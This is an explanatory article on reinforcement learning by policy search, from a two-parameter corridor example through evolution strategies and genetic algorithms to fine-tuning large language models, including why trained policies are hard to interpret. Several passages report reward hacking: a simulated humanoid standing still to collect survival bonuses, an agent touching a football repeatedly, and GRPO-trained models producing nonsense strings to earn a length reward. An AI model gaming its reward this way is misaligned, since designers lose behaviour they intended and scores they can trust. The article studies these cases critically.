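# Reinforcement learning by searching over neural network parameters, and why the resulting policies are hard to read

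## What is a policy, and what does it mean to search over its parameters?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score for how well they went. Unlike in supervised learning, nobody supplies the correct answers. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play board games, control robots and converse. One family of methods, policy search, tries out settings of a neural network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, and moves towards the settings that score better. The resulting networks often behave as if they had a purpose, although nobody wrote one into them. Their parameters are hard to interpret, even though anyone who has the file can inspect every one.

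In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the position of the pieces on a board, and takes an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, such as one game or one trip through a maze, and the return is the total reward of that episode.

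Many researchers discount the return, so that later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, gives an example in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. A final reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 to an agent that gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. That small difference is enough to favour quicker routes, so the discount in the training code produces an agent that an observer might well call impatient.

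A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. It could be a lookup table or a set of handwritten instructions, but in modern systems it is usually a neural network, which is a large formula built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds another number called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though people often call them all "weights". Listed together, they form the parameter vector θ. A network with 8 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 2 outputs has 4,866 parameters, which is very few by current standards.

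Fixing θ fixes the whole policy. Every policy in turn has an expected return, the average over very many episodes, which smooths out the luck of the starting situation, the randomness of the environment and the policy's own random draws:

J(θ) = the expected return of an episode in which the policy with parameters θ chooses the actions.

Policy search, as Murphy uses the term, means trying to maximise J directly with respect to θ. The possible policies can be pictured as a landscape, where each point is a setting of all 4,866 numbers and the height is J. A search starts somewhere, typically at random, and looks for higher points. In most problems the height can't be computed exactly because there is no formula for the environment, so the search estimates it by running some episodes and averaging their returns. Each return is a single number that doesn't describe the outcome that produced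 it.

### A corridor with a coin in it

An example with two parameters makes this concrete. An agent stands in a corridor with a coin one step away, either to the right (x = +1) or to the left (x = -1). The agent observes x. Its policy has one weight, w, and one bias, b, and it steps right with probability

s(wx + b), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^-z).

The function s squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1: s(0) is 0.5, s(3) is about 0.95 and s(-3) about 0.05. The agent takes one step. A step towards the coin earns 1, a step away earns 0, and the episode ends there. In training the coin is always on the right, so x is always +1, the return is 1 exactly when the agent steps right, and

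J = s(w + b).

This policy is close to the smallest possible neural network, a single unit with parameters θ = (w, b). At θ = (0, 0), the policy steps right half the time and J is 0.5. Any change that raises w + b raises J. A researcher without the formula could estimate J by running episodes. With 100 episodes at θ = (0, 0), the estimate would typically be off by about 0.05.

J depends only on the sum of the two parameters. The settings (3, 0) and (0, 3) therefore have the same expected return, about 0.95, and we can't tell them apart from any number of training episodes. If the coin is on the left, which never happened in training, the policy (3, 0) steps left with probability 0.95 and gets the coin. The policy (0, 3) gives x a weight of zero, so it steps right with probability 0.95, away from the coin. Someone who had watched only the training episodes would have said that both policies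 go for the coin.

The corridor is an easy special case. In Murphy's classification, it is a contextual bandit, a problem in which the action affects the reward but not what the agent encounters next. Choosing which advertisement to show on a web page is a standard example. In most reinforcement learning problems, an action changes later situations, and the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The corridor is therefore useful for showing the arithmetic of parameters, but it can't help answer questions about foresight.

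### Where the designer's objective ends up

Policy search is one of three main ways to get an agent to act well, along with planning and learning values. It puts the designer's objective in an unusual place. The corridor example is enough to compare all three.

A planning agent has a model, which predicts what follows from each action, and a stated reward function. Before acting, it works through possible futures, adds up the reward in each, and takes the first step of the best one. In the corridor, the model predicts that a step right moves the agent right, and the reward function gives 1 for a step towards the coin. When the coin is on the left, the planner computes 0 for right and 1 for left, so it steps left, whether or not it has ever met a coin there. Even if the agent learned its model from experience, the designer's objective remains a separate part of the program after training,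 and the agent uses it at every decision. Changing the reward to 1 for a step away from the coin reverses the behaviour at the next step, without retraining.

However, as Murphy notes, some methods use a learned model to compute a policy instead of looking ahead at each decision. Once deployed, the agent can then run on the policy alone, without the reward function.

An agent that learns values has no need of a model. It estimates, for each situation and action, the return it can expect after taking that action, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers write the estimate Q(s, a), where this s stands for the situation. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the agent corrects its estimate after every step, moving Q(s, a) a little way towards

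r + γ max Q(s', a'),

where r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor (0.99 in the example above), s' the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a' available there. Repeated corrections carry value backwards, from the situations that pay to the ones that lead up to them.

In the corridor, the estimate for "coin right, step right" goes to 1 and the one for "coin right, step left" goes to 0, provided the agent tries both. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each case, the ones for a coin on the left stay at their starting values. After training, the reward function no longer runs, and all that remains of the designer's objective is a set of forecasts in units of reward. A reader can tell from them that stepping right is worth 1 here and stepping left is worth nothing, but not whether the coin or the direction earned the reward. If the designer changes the reward,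 every forecast is out of date and the agent has to learn again.

An agent trained by policy search doesn't even contain forecasts of return. It consists of w and b, and its output of 0.95 is the probability of stepping right, which equals the expected return in training only because the corridor is so simple. The designer's objective was in the code that scored the training episodes, which nobody runs after training. It affects the trained network only through the value of θ. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes value-based methods, which define the policy implicitly through a value function, from policy optimisation, which represents it explicitly as a function with parameters. That function makes the rule for acting explicit but doesn't contain the reason for the rule.

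These distinctions are less clear in real systems. Many policy-search methods also learn a value function during training, because it makes the learning signal less noisy. Researchers call these actor-critic methods, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. The actor can work without the critic, so engineers can discard the critic when training ends. Other designers train goal-conditioned policies, which take a description of the desired state as an extra input and earn reward for reaching it. A person has given these systems a goal as an input, but it takes experiments to find out what the network does with it. Murphy's general diagram of an agent includes an internal goal, which the agent compares with its own state to compute the reward. That is a reasonable design, but a network produced by plain policy search, whose reward is computed outside the network, need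 not contain anything corresponding to that goal.

Murphy lists practical reasons for giving up a readable objective. Policy-gradient methods, which follow the slope of J, provably converge to a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves) for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning may diverge when it approximates the values. Policy-gradient methods also easily handle continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, because they never have to find the best-valued action among infinitely many. However, their estimates of the slope can be very noisy, and learning can be slow. None of these advantages or drawbacks concerns whether anyone can read the result.

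### Goals, plans, preferences and opacity

Reinforcement learning researchers often speak of the reward as the agent's goal. This reflects the reward hypothesis, quoted by Murphy, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The hypothesis may be workable as a claim about how designers can specify tasks, although they can specify them badly. For example, an agent rewarded for touching a football might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win the match. But we cannot use the hypothesis to determine what goal a trained network pursues. The corridor policies (3, 0) and (0, 3) could have come from the same reward function, yet they do opposite things when the coin is on the left. To describe trained policies, we therefore need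 some terms that do not refer to the reward.

An explicit goal representation is an identifiable part of a system that represents an outcome, influences which actions the system chooses, and redirects its behaviour when someone changes that part. Examples are a thermostat's temperature setting and the planner's reward function.

An implicit goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably brings about although no separate part of the system stands for it. Reaching the coin is a fair candidate for an implicit goal of the policy (3, 0), which does so 95% of the time whichever side the coin is on. Changing w from 3 to -3 makes the policy avoid the coin, so w redirects behaviour, but whether it "stands for" anything is philosophically debatable.

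A plan is an internal representation of future actions or states that influences the present action. A chess program has a plan if it computes a line of play and then makes the first move of that line. A policy can also produce a long, orderly sequence of moves just by responding well to each situation as it comes, so behaviour that looks planned is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems.

A preference is a disposition to choose one outcome over another across different circumstances. The circumstances must differ because a policy that steps right whenever the coin is on the right could prefer either the coin or the right-hand side.

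A network is opaque when it is hard to say what it will do, and why, even though every parameter is available. The corridor policy is not opaque, because a few lines of arithmetic give its behaviour in both situations that can arise. The network with 4,866 parameters is already opaque, and not only because it has so many parameters.

Anyone who looks inside a network for these things also has to distinguish its weights from its activations. The weights are the parameters, which stay fixed after training, and the activations are the values the network computes for a particular input. The policy (3, 0) always has weights of 3 and 0, but its activations depend on where the coin is. They are a sum of 3 and an output of 0.95 when the coin is on the right, and a sum of -3 and an output of 0.05 when it is on the left. Some networks also carry activations from one step to the next as a kind of memory.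 Such a policy can act differently on two identical observations because of what came before them, even though its weights haven't changed.

If the network has a plan for the game in progress, that plan must be in the activations, since the weights are the same in every game. A preference that persists across games, with nothing in the input to prompt it, must come from the weights. Researchers can record activations only for inputs they think to try. They can inspect all the weights without running the network, and the same weights apply to every input, but nobody designed them to be readable.

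How does a search that receives only scores find parameters that produce purposeful behaviour? Once it has, how much of that purpose can anyone recover from the policy's actions, activations or weights?

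## How does the search find a good policy?

The simplest search is random hill climbing. It starts with some θ, adds a small random number to every parameter, and runs some episodes with the changed copy. If the copy's average return is higher than before, the search keeps it. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous θ and tries another change. In the corridor, suppose the search starts at (0, 0), where J is 0.5, and the random change is (0.3, -0.1). Then w + b rises to 0.2 and J rises to s(0.2), about 0.55, so the search should keep the copy.

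The worse of two policies scores higher about one time in four, because averages over 100 episodes are each off by about 0.05, which is as large as the difference between the policies. The more elaborate search methods are mostly ways to get more information from noisy scores.

### Breeding from the best copies

A genetic algorithm works with a population of parameter vectors. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such et al., 2017) used a deliberately simple one to train networks to play Atari games. Each generation had about 1,000 networks. Every network played an episode, and the 20 with the highest scores became parents. To make a new network, the program copied a randomly chosen parent and added a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution) to every parameter.

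The best network also went into the next generation unchanged, so the search couldn't lose a good policy by mutating it. Since one lucky episode can give a mediocre network a top score, the researchers ran the top ten for 30 more episodes each before choosing which one to keep. The search made new networks only by mutation, whereas many genetic algorithms also mix the parameters of two parents.

The search ranks networks by score and never uses a gradient. Only the top 20 have offspring, and the network in 21st place is excluded whether it missed the cutoff by one point or a thousand.

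Such and colleagues also found a compact way to store the resulting network. A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, so the seed of the initial network and the seeds of its successive mutations are enough to rebuild every parameter. A few thousand bytes can encode a network of over 4 million parameters, but a reader can't learn anything from these seeds about how the network plays.

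### Estimating a slope from random perturbations

The evolution strategy that became popular in 2017 keeps a single θ. It creates randomly perturbed copies of θ, measures the return of each, and uses all the returns to estimate the gradient ∇J. The gradient lists the derivative of J with respect to each parameter and points in the direction in which J rises fastest. There is no formula for J to differentiate, so the method differentiates the probability density of the perturbations instead.

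Let ε be a vector with one entry per parameter, each an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, and let h set the size of the noise. Instead of J, consider the average return of the perturbed copies:

J_h(θ) = E[J(θ + hε)],

where E is the average over all draws of ε. Write u for the perturbed parameters θ + hε. They have a normal distribution around θ, with a density p(u; θ) proportional to exp(-|u - θ|² / 2h²), so

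J_h(θ) = ∫ J(u) p(u; θ) du.

On the right, θ occurs only in the density, and we do have a formula for that. Its derivative with respect to θ is p(u; θ)(u - θ)/h², which equals p(u; θ)ε/h because u - θ = hε. Therefore

∇J_h(θ) = E[J(θ + hε) ε] / h.

The search multiplies each perturbation by the return it produced, averages the results, and divides by h. It then moves θ a short way in that direction and repeats the process.

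Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, ran their perturbations in mirrored pairs, ε and -ε. Both are equally likely, so we can replace ε by -ε in the formula and average the two versions:

∇J_h(θ) = E[(J(θ + hε) - J(θ - hε)) ε] / 2h.

The average is the same as before, but an estimate from a limited number of draws is less noisy because anything the two returns share cancels out. If every episode's return were 1,000 points higher, the mirrored estimate wouldn't change.

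Here is one update in the corridor, starting from (w, b) = (0, 0) with h = 0.5. It uses (1, 1) and (1, -1) as the draws of ε to keep the arithmetic simple, though real draws would be messier.

- For ε = (1, 1), the two copies are (0.5, 0.5) and (-0.5, -0.5). Their expected returns are s(1) = 0.731 and s(-1) = 0.269. The difference is 0.462, and 2h is 1, so this pair contributes (0.462, 0.462).
- For ε = (1, -1), the copies are (0.5, -0.5) and (-0.5, 0.5). In both, w + b is 0 and the expected return is 0.5, so this pair contributes (0, 0).

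The mean is (0.231, 0.231). The exact gradient is (0.25, 0.25), since the slope of s at zero is 0.25. The estimate is lower because s flattens out on either side of zero, and h = 0.5 is large enough for this to affect the result. With h = 0.1 the same calculation gives 0.249, but the two returns would then be 0.55 and 0.45, which are much harder to tell apart by running episodes. Adding the estimate to θ moves it to (0.231, 0.231) and raises J from 0.5 to about 0.61.

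This calculation used exact values of J. If each copy runs only one episode, each return is 0 or 1. The (1, 1) pair then points the right way 53% of the time, contributes nothing 39% of the time, and points the wrong way 7% of the time. The (1, -1) pair, which should contribute nothing, half the time pushes the parameters in one direction or the other.

An evolution strategy climbs J_h, the average return of a cloud of policies, rather than J itself. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) contains a short proof that the strategy's plain estimate and one based on differences from the unperturbed return become the same as the number of perturbations grows. The proof uses the same perturbations for both estimates and doesn't require them to be tiny, so it doesn't show that the strategy measures the slope of J. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just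 a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, stress that the method is not motivated by tiny perturbations or by the gradient at any single setting.

The difference can affect behaviour. Such and colleagues tested an evolution strategy in a maze with a narrow passage, and in 8 of 10 runs it got stuck near the passage. According to them, a few copies could get through but many others hit the walls, so moving forward would have lowered the average score.

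### Changing the shape of the noise, or the network

In the worked update, half the effort went into a direction that has no effect on J. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) reduces this waste by starting with a round cloud of perturbations and stretching it along directions that have improved J. In the corridor, the cloud would lengthen along (1, 1).

The procedure, as Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets it out, draws a population from a normal distribution with mean m, overall step size σ and covariance matrix C. The matrix determines how far the cloud extends in each direction and which parameters tend to change together. The program ranks the samples and moves m to a weighted average of the best ones, perhaps the top half. It then updates C. If y is a successful step from the old mean, divided by σ, the simplest version of the update is

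C ← (1 - c)C + c yyᵀ.

The matrix yyᵀ stretches the cloud along y, which makes similar steps more likely in the next generation, and c is a small learning rate. Because y and -y give the same matrix, the update doesn't record whether successive steps agreed or cancelled. CMA-ES also keeps a sum of the mean's recent moves, called the evolution path, in which older moves count less, and it stretches the cloud along that path too. The path is long when steps keep going the same way, since steps back and forth nearly cancel in the sum.

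The full matrix C isn't practical for a large neural network. Even for the network with 4,866 parameters, it has about 11.8 million separate entries. Hansen's recommended settings imply that the time needed to learn the matrix grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, which could mean millions of generations for this network. Salimans and colleagues describe CMA-ES as extremely successful in low to medium dimensions, and people are still working on it. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026), for example, offers a framework for modern versions.

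NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, also changes the network's wiring. It is a genetic algorithm that starts with very small networks, usually with inputs connected straight to outputs. Mutations can change a weight, add a connection, or insert a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. The program gives each structural addition a historical number so that it can line up corresponding parts when it combines two parents with different wiring. It also groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species. Without this grouping, the search would usually discard a network with a new unit before later mutations had found good weights for it.

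NEAT can make θ longer by adding connections to the network, so the picture of a fixed landscape over θ no longer quite fits. Adding a connection has no derivative, so the program has to add it and test how well the new network performs.

### Varying actions instead of parameters

A policy-gradient method keeps the parameters fixed during an episode and tries different actions by sampling them from the policy. The basic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its derivation is nearly the same as the one above, except that the noise is in the actions instead of the parameters.

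Let τ stand for everything that happens in an episode, R(τ) for its return, and p(τ; θ) for its probability under the policy. J(θ) is then the sum of p(τ; θ)R(τ) over all possible episodes, and once again θ occurs only in the probabilities. Since the derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p,

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ)].

The probability of an episode is a product. It contains the probability of the starting situation and, for each step, the probability that the policy picks the action it did and that the environment responds as it did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from the derivative because they don't depend on θ. That leaves

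∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π(a | s; θ)],

where π(a | s; θ) is the probability of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Each term is the change in the parameters that would make one action more likely. The return determines how strongly to apply it.

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so each action's term in the gradient estimate can use only the rewards that followed. This is how the method assigns credit to individual actions. Researchers usually also subtract a baseline, such as the average return or a critic's estimate, which reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average.

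In the corridor at (0, 0), a step right has ∇log π = (0.5, 0.5) and earns 1, so it contributes (0.5, 0.5). A step left earns 0 and contributes nothing. Each happens half the time, so the average is (0.25, 0.25), which is the exact gradient. If a baseline of 0.5 is subtracted from the reward, a step right contributes 0.5 × (0.5, 0.5) and a step left contributes -0.5 × (-0.5, -0.5). Both equal (0.25, 0.25), so every episode gives the exact gradient.

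The noise is completely absent only because the policy starts at a probability of one half. REINFORCE has a lasting advantage, though, because no part of its update goes in the direction (1, -1). It gets from the derivative of the policy the fact that w and b have the same effect when x is 1, whereas an evolution strategy has to estimate this from returns. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) makes the same point in general terms. Neither kind of method uses the slope of the reward function, but a policy gradient uses the slope of the policy, which the researcher can compute without running the environment because the researcher designed the network.

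### How much of the reward gets through

All these searches turn reward into changes of parameters, but they pass on different amounts of information.

| Method | What it varies | What reaches the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | one copy of θ | whether the copy's average return beat the old one |
| Genetic algorithm, NEAT | a population (in NEAT, also the wiring) | which networks did well enough to reproduce |
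| CMA-ES | a population around a mean | the rank order of the returns |
| Evolution strategy | a population around θ | one return per episode, or its rank |
| REINFORCE | actions | the rewards that followed each action |

The evolution strategy uses only one number from each episode, the return, so engineers can split the work across many processors with little communication between them. Salimans and colleagues used as many as 1,440 processor cores. Each worker knew the others' random seeds and could reconstruct their perturbations, so it had to send out only its own returns. Workers in a policy-gradient system normally have to exchange whole gradients.

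Salimans and colleagues also replaced the returns with their ranks, which stops a few extreme episodes from dominating an update. Doubling every return would then leave the update unchanged. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, objected that such transformations make it hard to tell which objective the search is maximizing.

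REINFORCE gets more information from an episode because it uses what the agent saw, what it did and when the rewards came. But it still doesn't have access to the reward function itself, so two reward functions that give the same rewards in the episodes that occur produce the same updates, however much they differ elsewhere.

People often say that training "selects" for some kind of policy. This is literally true of a genetic algorithm or NEAT, because some networks reproduce and others don't. Hill climbing also selects, between two candidates at a time. CMA-ES selects the best samples but then averages them, so the next mean may be a policy that nobody has run. In the 2017 evolution strategy, no copy survives, and a bad copy influences the update as much as a good one by pushing θ the other way. Such and colleagues call the copies "pseudo-offspring" for this reason. REINFORCE has one policy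 and no population, so saying that it "selects" for a behaviour loosely means that the updates made the behaviour more probable.

### Why large networks looked out of reach

If the search perturbs all of a network's million parameters at once and the return goes up, we can't tell from that result alone which changes helped.

The size of the problem is easy to work out if J is nearly linear over the distance h. Let g be the true gradient and n the number of parameters. Two mirrored returns then differ by about 2h(g·ε), where g·ε is the dot product of the gradient and the perturbation, and the estimate from one pair is (g·ε)ε. Its average is g, but its average squared length is n + 2 times that of g. With 4,866 parameters, a typical single estimate is about 70 times as long as the gradient, and nearly all of that length is error.

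Averaging over N pairs divides the squared error by N, so it takes about n pairs, where n is the number of parameters, to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. A policy with 4 million parameters would need about 4 million pairs of episodes for one rather poor step, even if the returns had no randomness.

Policy gradients instead have difficulty with long episodes. Salimans and colleagues point out that the REINFORCE estimate multiplies the return by a sum with one term per action. If the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding part of the evolution-strategy estimate doesn't depend on the number of steps. Discounting or using a critic can reduce the variance of a policy gradient, but may bias it when actions have lasting effects.

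Vemula and colleagues compared the two difficulties by deriving upper limits, under certain smoothness assumptions, on the number of samples needed to get close to a point where J is flat. The limit grows with d² for exploration in parameter space, where d is the number of parameters. For exploration in action space, it grows with p²H⁴, where p is the number of values in each action and H is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and the required accuracy, parameter exploration has the lower limit when d is less than pH². For our network, with 4,866 parameters and 2 outputs, the two limits would be equal for an episode of about 50 steps. That number is only a rough guide because the actual number of samples needed may be below either limit.

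Their experiments matched the theory's predictions. Exploring actions worked better on a one-step task, classifying handwritten digits with a convolutional network, which has many parameters. On simulated control tasks, exploring parameters became the better method as the episodes got longer. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) mentions an extreme case in which exploring actions at random meant searching 6,000 dimensions, while exploring parameters at random meant searching only 17.

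However, the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of difficulty. The corridor policy has two parameters, but in training J depends only on their sum, so the search problem has one dimension. Salimans and colleagues give a similar example: duplicating every input to a linear model doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder, provided that we rescale the noise and the learning rate. The difficulty depends on how many directions in parameter space affect the return, which we can't tell from the parameter count. On Atari games, Salimans and colleagues got slightly better average results with a larger network than with a smaller one. We would need experiments to find out whether the argument extends to language models, which have billions of parameters.

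### The results of 2017 and 2018

Salimans and colleagues, at OpenAI, used an evolution strategy to train networks on 51 Atari games, with 720 processor cores running for about an hour per game. They compared the scores with published results for A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, which had trained for a day. The evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28, though it used a billion frames of play and A3C used 320 million. Some of the differences were large. The evolution strategy scored 21 on Pong, where A3C scored 11.4, but only 9.5 on Breakout, where A3C scored 551.6.

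At first, the search didn't work in some games because randomly perturbed networks tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen, so there were no useful differences to select for. The researchers fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using a fixed set of reference observations. This made early policies more sensitive to small differences in the picture.

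They also tested the evolution strategy on simulated robots, using networks with two 64-unit layers, and compared it with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. To match TRPO's final performance, the evolution strategy needed almost eight times as many simulation steps on a two-legged walking task but less than a third as many on a swimming task. Training a three-dimensional humanoid to walk, a harder task, took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Such and colleagues later noted that the released code specified a larger humanoid network, with two 256-unit layers and about 167,000 parameters, than the paper described.

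Such and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to train larger networks, with more than 4 million parameters. They tested it on 13 Atari games, some chosen because evolution strategies did especially well or badly on them. The table gives five of the scores. DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a deep network. Random search generates random networks and keeps the best, without building on earlier ones.

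| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 3,790 | 1,099 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 714 | 649 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,850 | 1,197 |

No method was best on most of the 13 games. A3C had the best score on four, and the other three trained methods had the best score on three each. The comparison is rough because DQN trained on 200 million frames and the genetic algorithm on a billion. Such and colleagues also said they lacked the computing power to test whether the differences between methods were significant for each game. On humanoid walking, the genetic algorithm did much worse than the evolution strategy, taking about 15 times as long to reach a slightly lower level of performance.

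The random-search column is the most surprising part of the table. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping across rows of moving ice floes and can then enter it for a large reward. One randomly generated network took 17 actions, going down four rows and back up three times while avoiding enemies, and entered the igloo as soon as it was complete. It then did the same on a harder level. Its median score over 200 different starts was 3,170, so the behaviour wasn't a memorised sequence that happened to fit one game. An observer would naturally say that the network was trying to build an igloo, even though the search had only selected it, without any training step to adjust its parameters.

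Such and colleagues concluded that good policies must be fairly common near the starting point in some of these games, which may be due more to the games than to the methods. Their genetic algorithm still beat random search on all 13 games, so its rounds of selection did help.

In one test maze, the reward for getting closer to the exit leads into a dead end. The genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy, DQN and a relative of A3C all failed to reach the exit. A version of the genetic algorithm that ignored reward eventually reached it. This version chose parents by novelty, meaning how far a robot's final position was from those of other robots.

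To see how simple the method could get, Mania and colleagues dropped the hidden layers and used linear policies, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The humanoid has 376 inputs and 17 outputs, so its policy has 6,392 weights. They searched with mirrored perturbations, much like the worked update above, but they also scaled each step by the spread of the returns, put the inputs on a common scale, and in some versions used only the best-performing directions.

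On a hopping task, the search needed about 89,000 episodes with only the first addition and about 2,000 with all three. The best humanoid policies averaged around 11,600 points, while earlier work had counted 6,000 as solving the task. A typical run reached 6,000 points in 21 minutes on 48 cores, using roughly a fifteenth of the evolution strategy's processor time. So the earlier successes had not depended on large networks, at least for simulated walking.

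The method needed so little computation that Mania and colleagues could repeat each experiment with 100 random seeds instead of the usual three to six. About 70% of runs succeeded on most tasks, but only 20% did on one of the walking tasks. The researchers warned that comparisons based on a few seeds, including many in the published literature, could easily mislead.

The runs also differed in what the humanoid did. The standard reward includes 5 points for every step on which it hasn't fallen over, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 points. At first the search found policies that stood still, so the researchers removed this bonus during training. The humanoid then learned to move, but with some seeds it hopped on one leg, walked backwards or travelled in a swirling motion.

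## Does the search work on networks with billions of parameters?

A large language model is a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the text with that token added becomes the next observation. An episode is one complete response. On a maths problem, a checking program might give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so a response of a thousand tokens has a thousand actions and a single reward at the end.

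Engineers first pretrain these models to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune them by policy search, usually with one of two policy-gradient methods, so the search starts from the pretrained parameters instead of the random ones used for the Atari and walking networks.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method, and its critic is often a second large network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and samples several responses to the same prompt instead. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the formula for a response's advantage, which is how much better it did than its group:

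A = (r - mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets -0.58. GRPO applies each response's advantage to every token in it, including any false starts in a response that ended well. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the prompt has no effect on the reward part of the update.

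Both methods also limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy. They divide each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the response. Once the ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, say from 1 to 1.2, moving it further no longer raises the objective.

### Thirty copies at a time

For a long time, evolution strategies looked hopeless at this scale. The earlier estimate implies that a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 7 billion pairs of episodes for one poor step.

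In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used 30 copies per step. They removed most of the 2017 strategy's refinements, including the mirrored pairs and the ranking of returns. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, and at each step they rescaled the 30 scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each copy wrote its most probable token every time, so the differences in score came from the parameters rather than from random sampling. The method doesn't compute derivatives of the network, which saves a great deal of memory.

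Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. They trained seven openly available models from the Qwen and Llama families. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO, first implementation | GRPO, second implementation | Dr.GRPO (a variant) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
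| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy came first on every model with the same settings throughout, although the researchers had tuned the policy-gradient methods separately for each model. However, the size of its lead depends a lot on which implementation of GRPO it is compared with. The 2025 version of the paper had only the first implementation, and reported an average gain of 36 points for the evolution strategy and 21 for GRPO. Dr.GRPO gains 29 points in the newer comparison. The extreme case is the smallest Qwen model, which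 policy gradients seemed unable to improve at all in 2025. The second implementation of GRPO got it to 13.0%, close to the evolution strategy's 14.4%.

The lead also seems to be partly specific to Countdown. Cognizant, the company behind the study, describes the method as "competitive" with reinforcement learning on maths benchmarks in *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026). It also reports clear improvements over the untrained models on Sudoku and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles.

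Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. They base this on a smaller experiment in which they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer briefly. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the reference answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs was weak or absent. Models trained with the evolution strategy didn't, even though they had no such penalty.

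One proposed explanation is that an evolution strategy maximizes the average return of many policies with slightly different parameters, so a trick that works only at one precise setting of θ adds little to the average. That is plausible, but averaging doesn't protect against a trick that still works after small changes to θ. The main comparison covers one model, one reward and four runs per setting, which isn't much support for a general claim about reward hacking.

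### An outside comparison

Most of the researchers on the original study work at Cognizant AI Lab, including Risto Miikkulainen, who co-invented NEAT. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, but passing peer review doesn't mean that the results have been replicated.

Ba and colleagues, who work at other institutions, come closest to an independent check. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. To match the amount of computation, they used 32 perturbations for the evolution strategy and groups of eight responses for GRPO. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the evolution strategy raised accuracy on GSM8K from 70.3% to 73.2%, and GRPO raised it to 78.1%. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the evolution strategy raised accuracy from 77.7% to 81.6%, and GRPO raised it to 84.7%. On a 7-billion-parameter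 Qwen model, the evolution strategy lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 91.0%, while GRPO raised it to 92.3%.

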